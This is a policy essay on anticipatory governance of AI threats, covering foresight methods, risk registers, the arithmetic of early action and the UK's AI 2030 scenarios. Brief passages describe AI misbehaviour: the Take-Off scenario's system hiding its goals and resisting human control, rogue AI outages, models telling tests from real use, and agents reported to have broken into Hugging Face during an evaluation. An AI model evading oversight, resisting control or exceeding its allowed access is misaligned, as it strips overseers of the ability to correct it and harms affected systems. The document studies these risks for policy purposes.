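# Anticipatory governance of emerging AI threats: scenario planning, early warning and their effect on policy

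## The basic terms of foresight and early warning

Anticipatory governance means organising government to act on a technology's possible future effects while intervention can still work. It relies on strategic foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. Officials and scholars developed the idea for other subjects, including terrorism, pandemics and nanotechnology, before governments applied it to AI. Most of the AI work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

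Governments now have four main kinds of AI threat in view:

- Cyberattack. AI can automate break-ins, which makes them faster and opens them to less skilled attackers, as the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) warns.
- Biological weapons. Someone could use frontier AI to help design one, a danger listed in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.
- Loss of control. An AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, and they cannot correct or stop it.
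- Concentration of power. The few companies or states that own the strongest AI systems gain leverage over everyone else. When Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European AI experts about risks to democratic societies, 55% picked this one, more than picked disinformation.

### Two accounts of anticipatory governance

Leon Fuerth was national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore. His 2009 paper, *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, describes anticipatory governance as a set of institutions, rules and norms through which a government uses foresight to reduce risk and respond to events early. It has four parts: a system that produces foresight, a network that carries the results into policy, a feedback system that measures how policies perform, and a culture in which officials will listen.

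Fuerth found the network to be the weakest part in Washington. American agencies had plenty of foresight. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range studies for the US intelligence community, sometimes drew on the work of hundreds of scholars, but he saw little sign that the results changed any official's mind. To fix poor feedback, he proposed that every policy sent to the president for approval come with a list of information streams to monitor, preset performance indicators, and periodic audits by teams that report independently to higher levels.

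Fuerth also distinguished foresight from vision, which is one fixed image of the future held with something like faith. People who practise foresight treat their assumptions as conditional and keep revising them. A minister who is certain that AI will transform the economy by 2030, or certain that it won't, has a vision.

In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, defined the term as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three main ingredients are foresight, public engagement, and integration, by which he meant social scientists working closely with natural scientists and engineers. Governance here includes much more than government. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), Guston counted liability rules, technical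 standards, codes of conduct, public protest and the choices researchers make in the laboratory as forms of governance. His centre ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. In 2008 the centre also convened lay citizens at six sites across the United States to deliberate on nanotechnology and human enhancement.

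If engineers redesigned a product after a workshop and no official heard of it, Guston would count that as a success, but Fuerth would not. Fuerth wanted to reach citizens mainly to build public support for long-range government, while Guston wanted them to help judge which futures are worth having.

Fuerth's version is easier to check, because one can look for a decision that foresight changed, but it leaves officials and their analysts to choose which futures to consider. Guston's version addresses that problem by consulting the public. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* discusses the criticism that the public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, so it is unclear what consulting them added. Official usage has leaned towards Fuerth's version. The OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) defines the term as the systematic use of strategic foresight throughout the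 system of governance.

Neither man was offering predictions. Guston traced "anticipation" to Latin words for taking possession of something beforehand, and insisted that it is not a synonym for "predict" or "expect".

### Five instruments and one example

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as break into a company's network unaided. It differs from a response capability, which is something a government can do in a crisis, such as order the shutdown of an AI system.

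The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier AI for dangerous abilities.

One of AISI's tests is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. AISI points out that the simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the result concerns a weakly guarded target.

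A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a given date, for example "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will break into a company network with active defenders without human help." Such forecasts are usually based on a trend. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that frontier models could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the earlier projections, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The change from 8 to 4.7 months raises the projected growth in task length over two years from 8-fold to about 34-fold.

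A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans and often given no probability. For example, a criminal group might use the AI system to enter forty mid-sized firms in one weekend, when the police can investigate only three. This scenario can be useful even if nobody believes it will happen. Officials can run a stress test, which checks how a policy would perform in each of several scenarios. They may find that a duty to report break-ins works well with three victims but overwhelms the office that receives the reports when there are forty. They can also hold a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which officials and others work through an invented crisis in assigned roles. Scenario writers usually build on a critical uncertainty, a factor that strongly affects the outcome but whose course is unknown, such as whether defenders will get the best AI tools before attackers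 do.

Horizon scanning is routine searching for early signs of change that may matter later. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* extends the search beyond the parliamentary term. Someone scanning might have noticed language models solving small security puzzles years before anyone built a 32-step test for them. The search is broad because the person scanning does not yet know which threat to look for.

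Early warning begins once somebody knows which threat to watch for. Analysts pick an indicator, an observable measure chosen in advance because a change in it suggests that the threat is nearer. They also set a threshold, the value of the indicator that triggers a response agreed in advance. For example, a government could have chosen the number of completed runs on The Last Ones as its indicator, one completed run as its threshold, and an urgent briefing for power and water companies as the response. If a run was completed but the government gave no briefing, that would be a warning-response gap, the failure of decision-makers to act on a warning.

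A risk register is a list of threats that an organisation ranks, usually by likelihood and impact, to decide what to prepare for. An unaided AI break-in could have its own entry, or it could raise the likelihood given to an existing entry for cyberattack. Foresight units do much of the foresight work. They are public bodies or teams that study possible futures for decision-makers. One example is Portugal's PlanAPP, which the OECD describes as steering the government's foresight work.

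### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can put odds on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where one cannot. River flooding is close to risk in this sense, because engineers have long records of water levels. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. Loss of control over an advanced AI system is a fair example.

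The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department responsible for each risk estimates its likelihood and impact. The department starts from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates the likelihood of that scenario occurring within two years for malicious acts, or five years for all other risks, and places it in one of five bands from below 0.2% to above 25%. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for instance, is in the 5–25% band with a catastrophic impact.

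Loss of control is hard to rate this way. Suppose one expert puts the chance over five years at 0.1%, which belongs in the lowest band, and another puts it at 10%, which belongs in the second highest. Their average, about 5%, falls on the border between two bands, and neither expert believes it. Setting aside the "highly unlikely extremes" is no easier, because the experts disagree about how unlikely the extremes are. Choosing the period is also awkward, because an AI system that defies its operators is neither an ordinary accident nor an ordinary attacker.

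The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens security, the economy or way of life. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, it accepts that probabilistic assessment works less well for such risks. Its analysts used scenarios, workshops and maps of how one risk feeds another, and they gave the AI entry no likelihood score. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next national register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. He pointed to a separate AI risk register in the science and technology department, which does include them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

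This avoids a false number, but planners cannot place a threat with no score on the grid they use to compare it with floods and power cuts. Defenders of the register can reply that a rough estimate at least forces planners to make the comparison, and that much preparation does not depend on the cause. The UK Government plans for consequences that many risks share, and a hospital's backup generator works whether a storm or an AI system took down the grid. The argument about shared preparation holds for generators but is weaker for response capabilities specific to AI, such as stopping a model that runs in another country's data centre.

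### Where the instruments came from

Scenarios grew out of the study of nuclear war, for which there were no statistics. Herman Kahn spent the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, writing accounts of how such a war might start and unfold. His colleagues Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers repeated anonymous questionnaires. In Europe, the German scholar Ossip Flechtheim founded "Futurologie", whose early followers cared less about forecasting than about adjusting present action towards a desirable future, according to *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*.

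The oil company Shell brought scenarios into business. Its planner Pierre Wack and his team described a disruption of oil supplies before the 1973 oil crisis. Wack later wrote that producing the scenarios was easier than changing how managers saw their world. Governments also adopted the method, and the UK has since written scenarios for AI.

Early warning has a military origin. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, investigators found that American officials had many relevant clues, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. In her 1962 history of the attack, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the true signals had been lost among irrelevant and contradictory ones. Cold War analysts responded with indicator lists. They wrote down the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel forward, and then watched for them.

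Technology assessment came from legislators who felt outmatched by the executive branch and by industry. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office studied the likely effects of new technologies and set out policy options without recommending one. Several European parliaments founded similar bodies in the 1980s. All of these bodies faced a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change.

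## The argument for acting before harm is shown

The case for early action usually starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change only while its effects are hard to foresee. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite this dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

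The dilemma alone doesn't favour early action. A pessimist could conclude from it that governments will always be either too ignorant or too late. To get from Collingridge to anticipatory governance takes four premises:

1. A technology gets harder to control as people come to depend on it.
2. Governments can learn enough early on to choose useful measures.
3. Early measures cost less than the harm they avert.
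4. Governments can act on what they learn.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge used the term entrenchment for the way businesses, habits and other technologies adjust to a new technology, so that changing it means changing them too. He studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure made mistakes in these projects slow and expensive to correct. He thought competition made the problem worse, because rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

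AI shares several of these features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the organisations that rely on them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) argues that governments should correct problems before they become embedded in infrastructure, working routines and market structures.

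One objection is that much AI is unusually easy to change late. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it overnight, which nobody can do with a nuclear power station. Even entrenched technologies can be changed, as when governments took lead out of petrol decades after drivers had come to depend on it. Collingridge proposed ways to keep a technology controllable, and *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind his dilemma.

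The objection is correct that acting late is worse in some cases than in others. A hospital that has built its records system around a hosted model will struggle if the model is withdrawn, but it can switch supplier. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Most control over such a model disappears on the day of release rather than gradually.

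### Possibilities that turn into facts

In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, described how talk about future technology goes wrong. A speaker raises a possibility, such as machines that read minds, then moves to a consequence that demands attention now, such as a privacy law for thoughts, and ends up treating the possibility as a fact. In one of Nordmann's examples, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a fair hypothetical question, but once the "if" is dropped, it becomes the charge that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in killing.

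Nordmann distrusted trend lines for the same reason. Paralysed patients using brain–computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and one workshop's draft minutes projected a speed close to natural speech by 2020. He complained that the phrase "if present trends continue" had become a virtual assurance.

AI governance is open to this criticism. Officials who spend a day planning for an attack in which criminals use AI to hack forty firms in one weekend may come to believe that such an attack is likely, though nobody has offered evidence that it is.

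However, human-level AI was one of Nordmann's examples of an incredible future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without it made a big assumption. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was treating the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to take it seriously. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems answered PhD-level science questions as well as subject experts. A government applying Nordmann's filter in 2007 would have excluded a subject it now has to deal with.

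Nordmann allowed for foresight that rests on evidence. His model was global warming, where the public and politicians first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. AI hacking now meets that standard, because AISI measures it and has underestimated the pace of the trend. Loss of control meets it less well. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for it, though those systems were improving in relevant areas. Nordmann's critique therefore seems most useful as a check on planners, who should keep the "if" explicit and say what evidence supports it.

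### Deciding on thin evidence

Even a real trend can be hard to interpret. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes which tasks it can solve. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

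Better access doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. METR, an independent evaluator, had high-level access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a government reading the published version would know less than METR.

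In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted that version. The 2026 edition adds the risk of entrenchment, which matters because companies build compliance departments around rules and officials defend them.

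The history of lead regulation shows that a rule based on expert advice can still protect people badly. In the 1930s, the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead, came to determine a limit for safe exposure that was wrong.

AI already has a candidate for the same mistake. Some governments decide which models to regulate by training compute, the number of calculations that went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set a line at 10^26. Such a rule can go wrong in two ways:

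- It can catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would cross the EU's line by the end of 2028.
- It can miss capable ones. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training total. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

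Changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't reflect the later training stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a limit based on loss alone would miss any danger that stage added.

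Defenders of early rules accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Collingridge went further. He doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply. He recommended keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and asking in advance what it would cost to undo a mistake. On this view, governments can act early without knowing the future, as long as they know which measures they could reverse, and that is much easier to find out.

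### What early action costs

Suppose a threat has probability p of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. A government can act now, at a cost of 10, and prevent the whole loss. It could instead wait to find out whether the threat is real. If it is, the government then spends 10 but prevents only a share q of the loss.

Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is not real, and 10 + 100(1 − q) if it is, so its expected cost is p × (10 + 100(1 − q)). Acting now is better when

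p > 10 / (10 + 100(1 − q)).

If late action still saves half the loss (q = 0.5), the government should act now once p exceeds about 17%. If late action saves 90% (q = 0.9), p has to exceed 50%. The threat is the same size in both examples, but the argument for acting early is weaker in the second because the government can still save more later.

The example is generous to early action, since it assumes that the early measure works perfectly. It is also harsh, since it assumes that the government gets nothing back if the threat turns out not to be real. Relaxing each assumption in turn gives these break-even values of p:

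| Share that late action still saves | Early measure prevents the whole loss | Early measure prevents 80 of the 100 | Government recovers half the cost if the threat is not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% | 25% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | never | 33% |

"Never" means that a poorly aimed early rule does less good than a well-aimed late one, so it isn't worth adopting at any probability. The last column supports Collingridge's advice, because a measure that the government can partly undo is worth adopting at a much lower probability.

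The case for acting early also depends on how much society loses by acting. It may lose little by asking companies to report test results, but it would lose far more by slowing the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a slowdown so that risk prevention can keep up, and also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who believes both has to count the delayed cures as a loss. If the loss from acting, whether early or late, is 40 instead of 10, the break-even probability at q = 0.5 rises from 17% to 44%.

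This narrows a dispute about how much evidence policy needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes seventeen researchers who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The arithmetic supports this standard for committal policy, but not for reversible steps that require few resources, some of which produce the missing evidence.

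Waiting may not reveal whether the threat is real, as METR's experience suggests. If the government would be just as uncertain later, it gains nothing by waiting, and acting now is better whenever p exceeds 10%. But false alarms weaken the case for acting early, because officials who have acted on several may ignore the next warning.

### Attention as a cost

Early action also takes up attention. Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource and thought that debates about enhanced humans were wasting it. He gave deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods, as an example of a neglected subject. Grunwald, writing on the ethics of nanotechnology, quotes a similar complaint from 2009 by Nordmann and Arie Rip that ethicists had become preoccupied with thought-reading devices at the expense of more important ongoing developments.

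People who work on discrimination or privacy can make the same complaint about AI, citing the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. It explains that a United Nations panel and other bodies cover the broader concerns, and it kept several present harms, including fraud and non-consensual intimate images. The narrower scope of one influential document doesn't establish that governments now do less about discrimination. Nordmann argued that speculation crowds out present problems, but he did not measure the effect.

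Campaigners on present AI harms and campaigners on future threats have some common ground. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, who argued that there isn't enough evidence of AI discrimination, a present harm, to warrant policy action. Others make the same argument about future threats. Both groups would therefore benefit from a lower standard of evidence for modest measures, though they still compete for staff and for the time of ministers and parliament.

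### Slow governments

The remaining premise is that governments can act on what they learn. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes such gaps partly to citizens, who adopt new tools quickly and expect better ones soon, and partly to an "increasingly dysfunctional" government. There is also considerable evidence that governments fail to act on foresight they already have.

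If governments are too slow, companies may end up setting the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting companies set the pace. He notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself.

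A government that can't act at all gains nothing from foresight, but a slow one has more reason to start early. If it needs two years to pass a law, it will save less by waiting than a government that needs two weeks, so its q is lower. It can also pass the law before the evidence arrives and leave only the trigger for later. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* mentions two kinds of arrangement that may ease the evidence dilemma in this way: applying specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

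### A fast threat and a slow one

If a developer publishes an open-weight model that can break into company networks, governments can still prosecute attackers and help firms repair their software, but they can't withdraw the model. If late action saves 30% of the loss, the break-even probability is about 13% for a measure that costs 10, such as a test before release, and about 36% for one that costs 40.

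The speed of AI progress makes late action even harder. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. AISI's trend implies 34-fold growth in hacking tasks in two years, and a government could easily take that long to pass a single law. The probability that AI can help attackers is also well above 13%, since criminal groups already use it. The case for inexpensive early measures is strong here, but whether expensive ones are justified depends on whether they would reach the developers who publish such models, some of whom are in other countries.

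The case for early action is weaker for job losses. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. If losses spread over several years, a government can watch the figures and then extend unemployment benefits or pay for retraining. Some people will suffer in the meantime, but late action might still prevent 90% of the harm, so the losses would have to be more than 50% likely to justify a costly programme today. Better employment statistics would be worth paying for even if the losses were much less likely.

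Governments may need to act early even when a threat develops slowly. Suppose a ministry gives one AI company its records, then its casework, then the training of its new staff. No single step is alarming, and in the first year the ministry could change supplier and avoid 90% of the eventual harm. After ten years, when no one on the staff remembers how to work without the system, it might avoid only 30%. The break-even probability has fallen from 50% to about 13%, although the technology has hardly changed.

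## How scenarios are made and what they can support

Whether an early measure works depends on things a government doesn't know yet, such as how many companies will develop frontier AI in 2030 and whether British law will apply to them. Scenarios let officials test the measure against several possible answers. The UK has written two sets of AI scenarios, one in 2023 and one in June 2026, and has explained how it made them.

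### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science advises UK ministers and officials on science. It wrote its first set quickly, to feed into the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts in academia, industry and government. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method:

1. List what nobody can predict. Research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, from compute shortages to public sentiment. The team clustered them into five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use, and global cooperation.
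2. Choose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. For AI capability, the low outcome was gradual improvement in systems that respond when a person calls on them. The high outcome was an early general intelligence that can set its own goals and improve itself.
3. Combine the outcomes and drop the combinations that don't make sense. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and kept 13.
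4. Vote. Experts helped pick the five combinations that were most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a narrative for each, putting back the detail that the two extremes had left out.

The third step needs only 40 judgements if the team judges outcomes in pairs. Five uncertainties give ten pairs of uncertainties, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes. Each pair of outcomes appears in 8 of the 32 full combinations, so if the experts wrongly decide that low AI capability can't go with heavy use of AI, they rule out a quarter of the possible futures.

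The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the five are not a sample of likely futures. Three of them put AI capability at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but that doesn't mean the office thought rapid progress was 60% likely. The scenarios also leave out any new UK policy, so that officials can add their own and see what changes. Leaving it out makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast would be, and the office deliberately included no largely benign scenario.

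### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science rewrote its scenarios with AISI and the science and technology department. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the five earlier uncertainties, renames some, and adds a sixth by separating job losses from adoption, since AI can spread widely without replacing many workers.

Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale covers the range of plausible outcomes in 2030, so even a 1 on AI capability means systems well ahead of those of mid-2026. A high score isn't necessarily good. A 5 on security means AI systems act as intended and people misuse them less, but a 5 on labour displacement means AI replaces many workers.

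| Scenario | AI capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in the first two of the five scenarios, continues at its current rate in the next two, and accelerates sharply in the last.

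- Slow Burn: AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work. Companies give it little autonomy, and job losses stay mostly in junior roles.
- Open Frontier: AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones. Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe, attackers generally outpace defenders, and rogue AI systems sometimes cause outages.
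- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks. Allied countries agree on safety standards and the economy booms.
- Transformation Economy: AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but two US companies hold nearly all of the market. British unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs.
- Take-Off: From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system hides its goals, resists human control and runs critical systems, while the US and China are too busy racing to deal with it.

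The two middle scenarios have the same AI capability but very different labour markets, which illustrates that capability alone may not determine what happens to work.

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios will leave gaps. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI gets more use, though law, cost or public distrust could hold adoption back. A second gap seems more serious. No scenario combines continued progress with poor security, so a department could test its plans against all five without considering an AI system that matches most people at most tasks and also escapes its operators' control. The 2023 set had a scenario close to this, *AI 'Wild West'*, which was set at 3 for AI capability and 2 for safety. Its successor, Open Frontier, sets AI capability at 1. Yet METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'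 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

### One policy in two scenarios

The Government Office for Science suggests asking which features of a scenario would help or hinder a policy, who would gain and lose, and what officials should start, stop or adapt today. UK officials could ask these questions about, for example, a law requiring AISI to test every frontier model before anyone offers it in Britain.

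In Transformation Economy, the law is fairly easy to run because only two companies develop the leading models and AISI has few to test. But Britain has little bargaining power, since it depends on both companies and access to the best systems can depend on a country's alliances. If the companies respond by releasing their models in Britain six months late, British firms fall behind. The law would work if Washington tolerated it. It would also give hospitals and banks time to prepare, because open-weight models in this scenario trail the leaders by about 18 months. Whatever AISI finds a closed model can do today, criminals could probably do with an open one after that delay.

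In the Open Frontier scenario, the law mostly fails. Many developers compete, several of them Chinese, and some publish their weights. A developer that sells nothing in Britain can ignore a British testing rule. Criminals can download a published model and remove its safeguards, while law-abiding British firms wait for approval. AISI can still test the model after release, but it gets no advance notice.

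This suggests splitting the policy. In both scenarios Britain needs people who can test any model quickly and pass on what they find. The power to block a release is worth much more in Transformation Economy, so ministers could fund the testing now and hold the power in reserve. They could also watch the gap between open and closed models to see which scenario is getting closer. The 2026 report puts that gap at around three months, which on this measure is much nearer to Open Frontier. (Planners who don't want to bet on either scenario can list the response capabilities that several scenarios call for, an approach known as capability-based planning.)

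The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended them further into the future and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It left out both scenarios in which progress slows, because it treated advanced AI as a given and asked how the health system would use it. This made the exercise more manageable, but it will not show the department which plans would waste money if AI falls short.

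### Stories, think-tank sets and AI drafts

*AI 2027* tells a single story and gives dates for its events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that automates its own programming in early 2027 and then its research, with a Chinese rival close behind. Near the end the story splits, and the company either races on and loses control of its AI or slows down and keeps control.

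Writers of a dated story have to commit to specifics at every step, such as who pays for the data centre, when the model learns to do research and what the Chinese government does next, so a reader can point to the step that seems wrong. The UK scenarios can skip much of this because they concentrate on conditions in 2030. But a single story is poorly suited to stress-testing policies, because a policy that works in *AI 2027* might fail if AI develops differently. The story's two endings help only a little, since they share a beginning.

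The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, produced a set of scenarios more like the UK's. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre says the team started with 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Several questions contain a number, which makes them easier to check. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster.

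Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team then removed groups of them by rules, such as these:

- If AI doesn't automate research, ignore the futures in which nobody knows how to align very advanced AI, because the systems are less dangerous.
- If AI doesn't automate research, there is no escalating US–China race.
- One developer can't lead everyone by a year while the US leads China by less than a year, unless there is an international agreement.
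- If powerful open-weight models are available, someone misuses them on a large scale.

Together, these four rules reduce 512 combinations to 210. The team then used judgement to group those into about ten storylines, and this less formal step reduced the number by a larger factor than the rules did. The fourth rule excludes powerful open models without large-scale misuse. The team thought this outcome was plausible but left it out because misuse mattered more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios, but the number of scenarios with misuse should not then be used to estimate the danger of open models.

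The centre also excluded people with direct industry ties from its panel of 20 experts, whereas the UK's 2026 reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Legg knows things about frontier AI that outsiders don't, but his employer has an interest in what governments conclude.

Scenario writers increasingly use AI as well. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that two-thirds of them used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to developing scenarios. Most valued it for saving time. Some also used it to challenge their thinking and look for blind spots. Only 10% of users had AI simulate policies.

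Respondents complained mainly about quality. They found AI output shallow or unreliable, biased towards English-language and Western sources, and weak at spotting improbable disruptions, which is a large part of what scenarios are for. Some spent so long checking facts that the work became mostly verification. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025) also raises a concern about "deskilling", in which practitioners hand their judgement to systems trained on "yesterday's knowledge". The respondents came from professional foresight networks and were describing the models of mid-2025, so the survey is a weak guide to what current models can do.

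Officials learn a good deal by arguing over which futures are internally consistent, and they miss this if they are given finished scenarios written by a model, however good the model is. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by designing a workshop on the future of recycling in the Swedish municipality of Borås. Generative AI was meant to increase participants' part in writing the scenarios, so that they would feel the results were theirs.

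### How quickly scenarios go out of date

In the 2023 scenarios, the low outcome for AI capability went out of date first. It described a system limited to "call and response", but by 2026 companies were selling agents that planned and carried out long tasks. The Government Office for Science replaced *AI Disappoints* with *Slow Burn*, explaining that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

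The evidence changed while the office was revising. Its 2026 report states that the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase in 23 months amounts to a doubling roughly every three months. An annex to the report gives an older estimate, across many domains, of a doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would have risen from 4 minutes to only about 40 minutes over the same period.

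By December 2026 AI had also passed the bottom of the new set's 2030 range in mathematics, within about five months of the set's publication. At the lowest score for AI capability, AI in 2030 supports scientific discovery but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, mostly from a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

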